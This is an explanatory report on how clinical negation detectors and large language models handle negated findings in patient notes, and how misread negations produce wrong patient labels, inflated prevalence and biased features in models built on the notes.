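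### Why the scores fall

Clinicians use different phrases in different types of note. "Denies" is a useful clue when a clinician reports a conversation with a patient, but radiologists usually write about images. Wu and colleagues ranked clues by how well they separated negated findings from others. The word "denies" within ten words before the finding ranked 13th across all four corpora combined but 1,195th in SHARP, whose notes contained only one example of a patient denying something. A classifier trained on SHARP would have had almost no chance to learn the word. The word "no" was among the strongest clues in every corpus, so simple negations that use it carry over well from one corpus to another.

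Annotation guidelines also differ between corpora, so a detector that follows one corpus's guidelines can score lower on another. A detector that ignores single-word negations such as "afebrile" follows the guidelines of three of the corpora, but it would miss 8.3% of the negated findings in i2b2.

The definition of a finding varies even more between corpora. The i2b2 annotators marked only medical problems, while SHARP's guidelines covered six types of term and MiPACQ's covered 17. The length of the marked text also differed. In the NegEx test set, annotators could mark a whole statement such as "Right ventricular function is normal" as one finding, whereas SHARP's annotators usually marked only the words that matched a medical vocabulary. Longer findings were harder to classify in all the corpora.

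None of these differences fully explained the results. The NegEx and i2b2 projects defined findings similarly, but classifiers trained on their data performed differently on some types of finding. Adding more outside data did not reliably help. When Wu and colleagues trained on growing portions of i2b2, scores on SHARP and MiPACQ stopped improving after about 20% of the data, while the score on i2b2 kept rising.

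Adding training data from other sources can make a detector worse. A classifier trained on i2b2 scored 0.954 on the NegEx test set, but adding SHARP and MiPACQ to its training data lowered the score to 0.699. The first score may be high because i2b2 includes notes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which also supplied the NegEx test set, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

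The 2014 paper "Negation's Not Solved" concluded that negation detection is easy to optimise but hard to generalise. Developers optimise a detector by adjusting its rules or training it on annotated notes from the place where they will use it. A detector generalises if it also works on notes it hasn't been adjusted for. Many published scores come from optimised detectors, so they show the accuracy a hospital might achieve after adapting the detector to its own notes, rather than the accuracy it will get on the first day.

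The Taiwanese study found the same pattern within radiology. Before local adjustment, NegEx had an F1 score of 0.889, NegBio 0.587, and NegBERT, a transformer trained on consumer reviews, 0.393. After Weng and colleagues changed the rules and retrained NegBERT on the hospital's reports, the scores rose to 0.921, 0.826 and 0.981. NegBio had a low starting score even though it was designed for radiology reports and had scored 0.959 on a public set of them. The new test also labeled speculation differently, so differences between the reports do not explain the whole drop.

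NegBERT had the lowest score of the three before local training and the highest afterwards. Consumer reviews are an extreme choice of training data for a medical detector, but detectors trained on clinical notes can also score much lower on outside notes. Weng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Miller and colleagues in which a transformer's F1 score was 0.95 on familiar notes and 0.583 on outside ones.

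### Has the gap narrowed?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show smaller drops, but they measure different tasks, so they are only weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

Bai, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes*. They trained transformers on i2b2 and notes from one New York medical centre to decide whether symptoms of long COVID were present. They then tested the models on 30 other notes from that centre and 100 notes from ten other US health systems. Their chosen model's F1 score for present symptoms was 0.82 at the home centre and 0.76 elsewhere (0.745 in the detailed results). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true drop could be smaller or larger.

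The drop came mainly from absent or uncertain symptoms that the model labelled as present. Recall was 0.75 at the home centre and 0.775 elsewhere, but precision fell from roughly 0.90 (calculated from the published F1 score and recall) to 0.74. The errors that Bai and colleagues describe fit this pattern. The model often failed to apply "negative for" to a list of symptoms separated by wide spaces, and it often labelled symptoms after "history of" as current. Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4, but only on 20 notes from the home centre, so their results don't show whether it would have performed better elsewhere.

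A larger language model's performance fell less in a related task. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 24 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on records from a sleep centre in Bern. Its average F1 score for identifying patients' other diseases was 0.92 on the Bern records and, without further training, 0.88 on 250 US discharge summaries. This result is encouraging, but the test covered the whole task of finding and classifying diseases, so a model can do well on it while still misreading some negations, particularly if other sentences in the record give the right answer.

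High scores at one hospital also do not show that a model will perform as well at another. GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 in the 2026 radiology study by Weng and colleagues, but the reports came from the same three Taiwanese branches as those in the 2023 study. Weng and colleagues expect performance to vary between institutions because radiologists differ in style, format and terminology.

Results can also differ greatly between tasks in the same language. RobBERT scored 0.931 on GP entries in the Dutch comparison, where it only had to judge findings that someone had already marked. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, gave it whole GP notes from the Utrecht region and asked whether each of nine signs and symptoms was present, absent or not reported. After training on 1,600 notes, RobBERT averaged an F1 score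 of 0.69 across the three answers, and a Dutch model trained on hospital records averaged 0.74. Part of the difficulty was that some negations were rare. GPs explicitly recorded chills as absent in only 0.3% of the 2,000 patients, about six people, so the models had almost no examples to learn from. Spiero and colleagues estimated that adequate performance required at least 800 annotated notes.

Models used without local training have also misread negations in German. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) compared two such models with a transformer fine-tuned on emergency medicine notes. The two models were unreliable at recognising negations, while the fine-tuned one performed consistently well. The paper attributes part of the problem to complex forms of negation that are common in German.

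Accuracy can drop seriously for one finding even when the average holds steady. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) reports that language models generally kept their accuracy when researchers moved them between groups of patients. However, one 70-billion-parameter model detected every case of suicidal ideation in notes about patients with nerve stimulators but only 80% in another set of notes. The published figures do not show how many of the missed cases involved negation.

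## Do large language models still misread negation?

Large language models still misread some negations, but how often depends on the task. Recent models do well at classifying a marked condition as present or absent, such as "pneumonia" in the sentence "No pneumonia". Their results are mixed when they have to answer a question about the same note, such as "Does this patient have pneumonia?" Search tools that compare texts by similarity often ignore negation altogether, which matters when someone is looking for patients without pneumonia. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of performance on the others.

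### Classifying a marked finding

Kocaman and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with other systems on the 2010 i2b2 test set. GPT-4o's F1 score for absent findings was 0.891, slightly below NegEx's 0.897 and well below the 0.975 of the fine-tuned Llama model, which also beat GPT-4o in most other categories. GPT-4o did particularly poorly on possible findings, scoring 0.692.

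The comparison favoured the trained models. Llama had learned the i2b2 annotators' rules from notes they had labelled, while GPT-4o was given only a one-line definition of each status. The researchers worked for John Snow Labs, which had a commercial interest in the result.

GPT-4o's results are a poor guide to how newer models perform. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 in the radiology test by Weng and colleagues, but the reports and labelling rules differed from those of i2b2, so the gap between its score and GPT-4o's does not measure progress. Some language models do much worse without training for the task. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a Mistral model had the lowest scores on German emergency notes among the models without this training, and it had particular difficulty with negations that depended on context.

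GPT-4o did well in a larger labelling project. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) had it read German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb and mark 25 to 29 conditions in each report as present, absent or uncertain. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, checked the labels for 2,271 reports and found 60,618 of 61,488 (98.6%) correct.

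That percentage makes the task look easier than it was. Most patients probably had only a few of the listed conditions, so a program that marked everything absent would also have scored well. The form had no option for conditions the radiologist never mentioned, so the score does not separate negated findings from unmentioned ones. The student also corrected GPT-4o's answers instead of labelling the reports from scratch, which makes errors easier to overlook. Even so, 24% of the reports had at least one wrong label, as calculated from the published totals.

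The reviewers identified uncertain findings in 238 reports, and GPT-4o detected the uncertainty in 147 (62%). In both studies, GPT-4o handled uncertain findings much less reliably than its headline scores suggest.

### Answering questions from memory

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a much lower score. Wang and Chen collected 289 guideline documents from US professional societies and insurers, and used GPT-4o to write questions with the answers "Yes", "No" or "No evidence". GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from 2024, answered 56.3% of these questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "No". For example, one guideline stated that dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, adds no benefit to physiotherapy for chronic neck pain, but GPT-4o-mini answered that it does.

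The test used guidelines rather than patient notes, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. The test also probably did not measure reading. Wang and Chen attribute many of the errors to complex negative wording, but their methods suggest that GPT-4o-mini was given the question without the guideline. If so, its incorrect "Yes" about dry needling reflects missing knowledge rather than a misread sentence.

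Wang and Chen also asked the models about 8,500 questions based on systematic reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question. These results show whether the models favoured "Yes" in general. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model, given only the question | Correct when the answer was "Yes" | Correct when the answer was "No" | Times it answered "Yes" (about 5,170 would be right) |
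|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 40% | about 5,700 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 65% | about 4,700 |

GPT-4o-mini was biased towards "Yes". GPT-5 was still less accurate on questions whose correct answer was "No", but it answered "Yes" less often than the reference answers did, so a general bias towards "Yes" cannot explain its errors.

Most of the errors disappeared when the models could read the relevant abstract. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67.8% to an estimated 93.2% for GPT-5. Missing knowledge therefore seems to have caused more errors than misread negation, but these scores combine all the answers, so the models may still be weak on "No" answers.

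Newer models still have trouble when the question itself contains the negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and proprietary models on general-knowledge questions. In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer after the researchers negated the question. For example, a model asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain might still answer "Madrid".

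Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to particular components inside the networks. Some of these suppress the original answer, which can survive if the suppression is too weak, and promote a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". Consistent with this, the failures became less common when the researchers trained models to shift further away from answers they had originally given with high confidence. These questions also test recall, so the 37–71% range does not apply to a model that has a patient's note in its prompt.

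### Answering questions about a text

Models do better when they have the text and a simple question. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They used sentences from chest X-ray reports that other researchers had altered to introduce errors, such as changing "a left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) to "no left pleural effusion". Jev had to judge whether the original report supported each sentence. It caught 91.9% of the sentences in which a finding had been changed from present to absent.

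Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on three invented findings. It classified all three correctly in each of five runs, including recognising that "No pleural effusion" contradicted a report of an effusion. Three examples are too few, and these were too simple, to show how often it would fail on real notes.

*ClinicalBench* is a larger test of 2026 models, with 110 questions about negation based on the hospital records of 43 patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.5% when given all of a patient's notes and 72–76% when given passages selected by a search tool. It scored 89.1% when the prompt also included extracted facts with labels such as "present" or "absent".

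Those scores are poor estimates of how often the model reads a negation correctly. The benchmark's scoring program looks for keywords, and one system that refused to answer nearly every question scored 99.1% on negation because its standard refusal happened to contain the right words. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 74.5% when given no notes. Physicians who audited samples from the whole benchmark judged more than half of the reference answers defective. The benchmark's author also built the system that supplies the labelled facts and founded a start-up that is exploring its use.

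No published test appears to measure how well the most capable models released since mid-2026 recognise negation in patient notes. Judging by the results for GPT-5.3 Chat, these models probably handle plain negations in radiology reports well. Their accuracy on long records, shorthand and hedged statements is unknown.

Models that interpret images can wrongly report that a finding is absent. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests whether medical image-and-text models choose a statement such as "No X" for a chest X-ray that shows X. The models often did, and the rate changed with the wording even though the images stayed the same. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, failed most often with "No evidence of X" and "Clear of X", while a model from Alibaba's Qwen family failed most often with "X is not present". Misreading the images cannot explain these differences, so part of the problem must lie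 in how the models process the negated phrase.

Extra training on negation helps small models a little. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained several models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. On questions about negated passages, the accuracy of BERT-large, an older transformer, rose from 46.8% to 48.3% after training on words such as "not", and to 50.1% after training on negations inside words, such as "uncomfortable". Clinical notes contain similar words, such as "afebrile", but Tan and Blanco did not test clinical text.

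### Searching by similarity

Many search tools use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An embedding model converts the query and every stored passage into such lists, and the tool returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and scores a pair 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some clinical assistants use this method to choose which parts of a patient's record a language model will see.

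Embeddings capture topic much better than negation because models learn them from the contexts words appear in. "Has pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" both appear near words such as "cough", "X-ray" and "antibiotics", and they share their most distinctive word. Their embeddings can therefore be very similar even though the statements contradict each other.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, a widely used embedding model. MPNet rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). A search for the first sentence would therefore rank the contradiction above the agreement.

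MPNet also did worse than chance on NevIR, a test of how well search models handle negation. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. MPNet succeeded on 8.1% of items, while random guessing would succeed on 25%. A model that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, and so fails the item.

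A similarity search can treat a symptom as present even when the text correctly labels it as denied. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that matches patients' symptoms to terms in a medical vocabulary. In a test on 750 cases, the tool matched 26 denied symptoms to terms for present ones and then counted them as evidence for a diagnosis. For example, it matched "DENIED: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) to "Hemoptysis". It also matched "No remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance.

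### Can filters or training fix the search?

A simple filter for negation words can help a great deal. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues at GE HealthCare built tools to find research abstracts that support or contradict a medical claim (*Negation is Not Semantic*, 2026). They compared embeddings with keyword search on 188 test items. In some versions, the search for contradictions used a filter based on NegEx, which kept only sentences with one of 23 negation patterns. A separate language model then checked whether each remaining sentence contradicted the claim.

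The table shows the mean reciprocal rank. An item scores 1 if the first correct result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Search method | Negation filter | Supporting abstracts | Contradicting abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | No | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of each query | No | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings | Yes | 0.786 | 0.766 |
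| Keywords | Yes | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The missing filter seems to explain the score of 0.023 at least as well as the embeddings, which Sahoo and colleagues blame. In their tests, keyword search also failed without the filter, and embeddings did slightly better than keywords when both used it. The version that scored 0.023 also ranked results with a complicated formula, which the researchers think may have pushed genuine contradictions down the list. They chose keywords with the filter for their final system because it had the best combined score and needed much less computing power.

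The final system did far worse in a 2025 competition that used a larger collection, about 30 million PubMed records. Under their strict criteria, human assessors gave it a precision of 5% and a recall of 6.7% for contradicting evidence. Three of the eight systems they assessed scored zero. Both tests used research literature, so neither shows how well such a filter would work on patient notes.

Developers can also train the embedding model itself to recognise negation. Truong and colleagues took about 31,000 sentences and used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each. They then trained MPNet to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") than to its negated ones ("I will not go to school").

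After this training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, but the model still failed on most pairs. On altered statements from biomedical papers, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and the correct ordering rose from 0.16 to 0.47. However, the average score on general search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8, so a hospital that adopted such a model might get better results for negated queries and worse results for others.

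The same approach has had some success with models that match medical images to text. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found systematic errors with clinical negation in models based on CLIP, which embeds both images and text. After retraining only the part that processes text, the models handled negation better, but results varied with phrasing and accuracy fell slightly for statements that a finding was present. The training data covered a single condition from one institution, so the improvement may not carry over to other findings or hospitals.

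## How does one misread sentence become a wrong label for a patient?

Whether a misread sentence makes a patient's label wrong depends on the rule for combining mentions of a condition. Many labellers mark the condition as present if any one mention is read as present, so a single missed negation can turn a patient without pneumonia into a case. Clinicians often rule out pneumonia in many more patients than have it, so a large share of the labelled cases can be false even when the detector rarely errs.

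Suppose a hospital has notes on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have pneumonia. The notes mention pneumonia once as present for each of those 500, once as absent for each of another 3,800, and not at all for the other 5,700. The detector misses 5% of negations and wrongly marks 2% of present findings as negated.

| Patients | Labelled as having pneumonia | Labelled as not having it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with pneumonia | 490 | 10 |
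| 3,800 with pneumonia ruled out | 190 | 3,610 |
| 5,700 with no mention | 0 | 5,700 |

Of the 680 positive labels, 490 (72%) are correct. Sensitivity and specificity are both 98%, so a developer who checks only those two figures would not notice the problem.

If the detector misses 20% of negations, 760 patients get a false label and only 39% of the positive labels are correct. This miss rate is realistic, since NegEx missed 22% in its original test. For rarer diseases, a smaller share of positive labels is correct. With 50 true cases instead of 500, and the same 3,800 patients in whom doctors ruled the disease out, only about one positive label in five would be correct even if the detector missed just 5% of negations.

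The errors also inflate the number of cases. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives the formula:

observed prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the example, the observed prevalence is 5% × 98% + 95% × 2%, or 6.8%, although only 5% of the patients have pneumonia. At the 20% miss rate, the specificity falls to 92% and the observed prevalence rises to 12.5%. Analysts who know the labels' error rates can reverse the formula to correct a count.

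### More mentions, more chances for an error

Suppose that each of the 3,800 patients has five negated mentions, and that the detector labels a patient a case if it reads even one mention as present. Suppose also that misreading one mention doesn't make it more or less likely to misread another. The chance that it reads all five correctly is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so it mislabels about 23% of these patients, or 860 people. If the 500 true cases still have one mention each, only about 36% of the positive labels are correct.

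*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* reports a drop of this kind in patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The researchers had about 85 notes per patient and kept the most severe complication the software found in any of them. For the main complications, their rules had a precision of 0.84 for single notes but 0.48 for patients. GPT-4's precision fell less, from 0.86 to 0.68. The researchers warn that combining many notes may overstate the number of complications.

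Repetition probably explains only part of that drop. The rules' recall also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, and reading more notes cannot lower recall when one mention is enough to label a patient. A more likely reason is that the reviewers who judged the patients had records that the software lacked. Negation was only one source of false positives. For example, the software sometimes counted a narrowed neck artery as a narrowed bowel.

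Errors have little chance to build up when there are few notes per patient. In *Development and Validation of a Rule-Based Natural Language Processing Algorithm*, Qian, Chau and colleagues (2025) searched 2,153 Hong Kong hospital notes on 1,000 patients for falls. They counted a patient as a faller if any note described a fall. In their test set, precision was 87.5% for notes and 89.7% for patients.

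### Copied sentences

When clinicians copy text from one note to the next, the detector's errors are correlated. If a patient's five mentions are copies of one sentence, the detector will usually classify all five the same way. It then mislabels the patient only if it misclassifies that sentence, so the share of patients mislabeled stays near 5%, or 190 of the 3,800.

Copying is very common. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes from one US health system. They found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient, and the share approached 60% in records with many notes. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites a study that found 78% redundancy in residents' handover notes and 54% in progress notes.

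If about half of a patient's mentions are copies, five mentions are equivalent to two or three independent ones, and the detector mislabels 10–14% of the 3,800 patients. This estimate is rough because Steinkamp and colleagues measured copying across all text, not specifically in negated findings. The detector can also label copies of the same mention differently if it uses the surrounding words and those have changed.

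Copying also creates an error that a perfect detector would not catch, because a statement that was true when a clinician wrote it can be false by the time someone pastes it. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied text in 173 notes by residents in an intensive care unit and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions, but one note included "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had received two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. A copied "no pneumonia" can go out of date in the same way.

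### Which rule should combine the mentions?

The table below compares four rules in a variant of the example where every patient with any mentions has five, and errors are independent. The last column covers patients who had pneumonia and recovered, so it is recorded as present in one early mention and absent in four later ones.

| A patient is a case if | False cases among the 3,800 | True cases found, if all five mentions say "present" | True cases found, if only the first says "present" |
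|---|---|---|---|
| any mention is present | 860 | 500 of 500 | 492 of 500 |
| at least two are present | 86 | 500 of 500 | 91 of 500 |
| most are present | 4 | 500 of 500 | 7 of 500 |
| the latest is present | 190 | 490 of 500 | 25 of 500 |

The "any" rule finds nearly every true case but produces the most false ones. Requiring two mentions or a majority removes most false cases but misses patients whose disease was brief or rarely mentioned. The "latest" rule depends on a single reading, so repeated mentions don't affect its accuracy. It works for labeling what a patient has now, but not everything they have ever had.

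The stricter rules offer no protection when the mentions are copied. If all five mentions are copies and the detector reads them the same way, every rule in the table produces 190 false cases, because each misread sentence counts five times.

Labellers for X-ray reports often use the "any" rule, under which one positive mention is enough to label a finding positive. The widely used labeller described in *CheXpert* (2019) follows this rule. If a finding has no positive mentions, it is labelled uncertain if any mention is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. The labeller also treats a mention as positive if it matches none of its patterns for uncertainty or negation. A single negation it doesn't recognise therefore makes the finding positive for the whole report, even if every other mention is correctly read as negative. The labeller in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*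 (2026) still gives positive sentences priority over uncertain ones, and uncertain ones priority over negative ones.

*CheXpert* labels a report "No Finding" when no disease in it is positive or uncertain. A healthy patient can lose this label if the labeller misses a single negation, and a sick patient can receive it if the labeller wrongly reads a disease as negated. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports with the label and agreed with it in only 64.1% of them. The published figure does not separate diseases wrongly read as negated from diseases that the labeller failed to recognise.

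*PrecLLM* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote. A small language model read each passage about a condition and answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". The researchers dropped the unknowns before counting the votes, and the result could be "undecided". *Combining Free Text and Structured Electronic Medical Record Entries* describes a version of the "at least two" rule for respiratory infections that required two different symptoms the clinician had not denied. Under that rule, a single missed negation can create a case only if the note also mentions another symptom as present.

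How the software handles negation matters less for patients with many clear mentions. *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* ranked patients by the evidence in their notes and checked the top 200 for suicide attempts. Only one patient's mentions were all negated, and removing that patient raised precision from 96.5% to 97%. Negation handling may matter more for patients lower on the list, whose evidence is weaker.

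### Why the errors are not random

Cheng and colleagues call a label error random if it does not depend on any condition, and systematic if it depends on particular features. Random errors harmed their simulated models less than systematic errors did. Negation errors are largely systematic, because a detector tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same wording appears.

A GP who writes "fever -" instead of "no fever" can cause a missed negation in one patient after another. Errors also vary with the type of note, as in the Dutch comparison. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, point out that a labeller may also be less accurate on reports in some languages, which would concentrate the wrong labels among certain patients.

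Error rates also differ between hospitals. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* tested one program that looked for unstable housing in the notes of three health systems. Among patients whose housing was stable, it wrongly flagged 31% at the first system, 11% at the second and almost none at the third. Precision, however, was lowest at the second (0.45, compared with 0.73 at the first and 1.00 at the third), because only about a tenth of its patients had unstable housing, compared with half at the other two. These figures cover all the program's errors, not only those involving negation.

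Patients also differ in how often their doctors consider a disease. People with chronic lung disease may have pneumonia ruled out at many visits, and under the "any" rule each negation adds another chance of a false label. The false labels would make chronic lung disease look more closely linked to pneumonia than it is.

Correctly recorded diagnoses can also mislead. *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia* found that, among 228,392 people, dementia diagnoses often rose for a short time after a new diagnosis of various other conditions. Most of these links weakened over time, which suggests that contact with doctors had made a dementia diagnosis more likely.

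Errors can also fall mostly in one direction. Li, Dere and colleagues, in *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, compared labels for an enlarged heart with the heart's measured width on 246,904 chest X-rays. In 13% of the images, the heart measured as enlarged but the CheXpert labeller did not label it as enlarged; the reverse happened in 1.4%. Radiologists may not have mentioned some of these enlarged hearts in their reports, so Li and colleagues also ran the language model Llama 3.1 on the same reports. In 5.2% of cases, Llama found an enlarged heart and CheXpert did not; the reverse happened in 0.089%. Llama's labels also agreed better with the measurements, so CheXpert was probably missing findings that were in the text. It is unknown how many of these misses involved negation.

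A labeller can lean towards false positives even if it handles negation well. In *Phenotypic Diversity in Multiple Sclerosis*, GPT-5.2 marked more symptoms as present than human annotators did, but a review of the disagreements found no sign that it systematically mistook negated symptoms for present ones.

### Errors that fall equally or unequally on patient groups

Label errors that are equally common in every patient group tend to make the groups look more alike, while errors that are more common in one group can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. The invented figures below show an example of each effect, with 5,000 patients per group and a labeller that finds 98% of true cases.

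| | True cases | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal errors:** group A | 500 | 490 | 180 | 13.4% |
| **Equal errors:** group B | 250 | 245 | 190 | 8.7% |
| **Unequal errors:** group A | 250 | 245 | 150 | 7.9% |
| **Unequal errors:** group B | 250 | 245 | 50 | 5.9% |

In each group, the labeller wrongly marks 4% of the patients without the disease as having it. The disease is twice as common in group A as in the other group, but it looks only about 1.5 times as common in the labels.

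In this example, the disease is equally common in groups A and B, and the detector misses 5% of negations in each. Doctors ruled the disease out in 3,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, so group A gets three times as many false labels. As a result, the labels make the disease look a third more common in group A. A sentence-by-sentence test would find the detector equally accurate in both groups.

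Few studies have checked real labels for such differences. In the radiologist's review of "No Finding" labels, accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Older patients often have several diseases, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to classify. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not compare groups because the organisations that controlled the data did not allow documents to be linked to patients.

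### When the error is in a feature

A wrong label does its harm during development, when the model learns from it, because the model no longer needs labels once it is in use. If the 680 positive labels in the first example accompany chest X-rays, 190 of them train the model to identify pneumonia in X-rays of patients who don't have it.

A wrong feature can do harm both in training and when the software processes a new patient's notes. *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models* describes a suicide prediction model whose features came from more than 120 million notes. The researchers searched for 480 concepts, such as symptoms and diseases, and used ConText to tag those that were negated or concerned a relative. If ConText missed the negation in a phrase such as "denies feeling hopeless" during training, the patient's features would be wrong, but the recorded outcome would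 be unaffected if it came from another source. When the model is in use, the same mistake could directly change a patient's risk score.

A model can partly adapt to feature errors if they stay the same. Suppose 40% of patients with pneumonia later need intensive care, compared with 2% of everyone else. In the first example, the software records pneumonia for 680 patients, of whom about 200 (29%) will need intensive care. A model trained on these records learns a risk of 29% for a patient with recorded pneumonia, which is correct on average even though 190 of the 680 never had pneumonia.

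The model's predicted risk of needing intensive care becomes wrong if the negation detector's error rate changes. At a similar hospital where the detector misses 20% of negations, the software records pneumonia for 1,250 patients. The model predicts that 29% of them will need intensive care, but only 17% will.

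## How much do misread negations harm the models built on the notes?

The most direct test so far compared models with and without a negation detector. Without the detector, some models that used only the notes performed much worse, but models that also used laboratory results performed almost the same. No published experiment appears to have varied only the share of negations that a detector misreads, so the effect of raising that share from, say, 5% to 20% is unknown.

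### Switching the detector on and off

*Negation Detection for Clinical Text Mining in Russian* (Funkner, Balabaeva and Kovalchuk, 2020) used the records of 3,434 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Russian doctors often ask such patients about past heart attacks, strokes and high blood pressure, so the histories contain many denials.

The researchers extracted diagnoses from each history twice, once with a plain term search and once with the help of a negation detector. They trained three types of model on each version with the same settings: random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbours model, which bases its prediction on the ten most similar patients. They tested the models on a third of the data. The F1 scores below measure the models' predictions, not the detection of negations.

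| Prediction and model | Notes only, detector off | Notes only, detector on | Notes and lab tests, detector off | Notes and lab tests, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: random forest | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Surgery: XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Surgery: nearest neighbours | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Outcome: random forest | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Outcome: XGBoost | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
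| Outcome: nearest neighbours | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When the models also used lab tests, the negation detector changed their scores by between −0.01 and +0.02. The lab results probably already contained much of what the corrected diagnoses would have added. Most of the models that used only notes to predict the patient's outcome predicted the same outcome for everyone, so negation handling could do little to improve them.

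The jump from 0.39 to 0.71 is the largest effect in the table, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The same change to the features raised the nearest-neighbours score by only 0.01, and Funkner and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges. Besides handling negation, the detector used the whole history, including treatments, and found high blood pressure in about 20% of the annotated histories where the term search had found no mention of it. It overruled the term search because of a denial in only about 8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding more true cases. The detector also used the phrase "perform stenting" as a clue to a past heart attack, so this feature may have carried some information about surgery.

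A model without a negation detector misses every negation. Two reasonable detectors differ much less in their error rates, so a hospital choosing between them should probably expect a smaller effect than the table shows.

### A smaller effect in intensive care

In *Effects of Negation and Uncertainty Stratification on Text-Derived Patient Profile Similarity*, Slater, Karwath and colleagues (2021) found only a slight benefit from removing negated terms. They used software to list the symptoms and signs mentioned in the notes from 1,000 visits in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The software found 43,953 mentions and marked 18% as negated and 7% as uncertain.

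They then compared every pair of visits. For each term in one visit's list, a program looked for the closest term in the other visit's list, giving more weight to matches on rare terms. If the lists are informative, the visits most similar to a given visit should often share its main diagnosis.

The table gives two measures of how often they did. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a pair of visits with the same diagnosis gets a higher similarity score than a pair with different diagnoses. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

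| Terms in the lists | AUC | Visits with the right diagnosis among the ten most similar |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.774 | 606 of 1,000 |
| Negated terms removed | 0.780 | 615 |
| Uncertain terms removed | 0.780 | 599 |
| Both removed | 0.789 | 619 |

Removing both kinds of term put the correct diagnosis in the top ten for 13 more visits, or 1.3% of the total. The improvement was statistically significant but small for a change that removed a quarter of the terms.

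Slater and colleagues point out that an important symptom usually appears several times in a patient's notes, so misreading one mention as negated is unlikely to remove it from the patient's list of symptoms. Repetition doesn't protect against missed negations, because each repeated denial is another chance for an absent symptom to be recorded as present.

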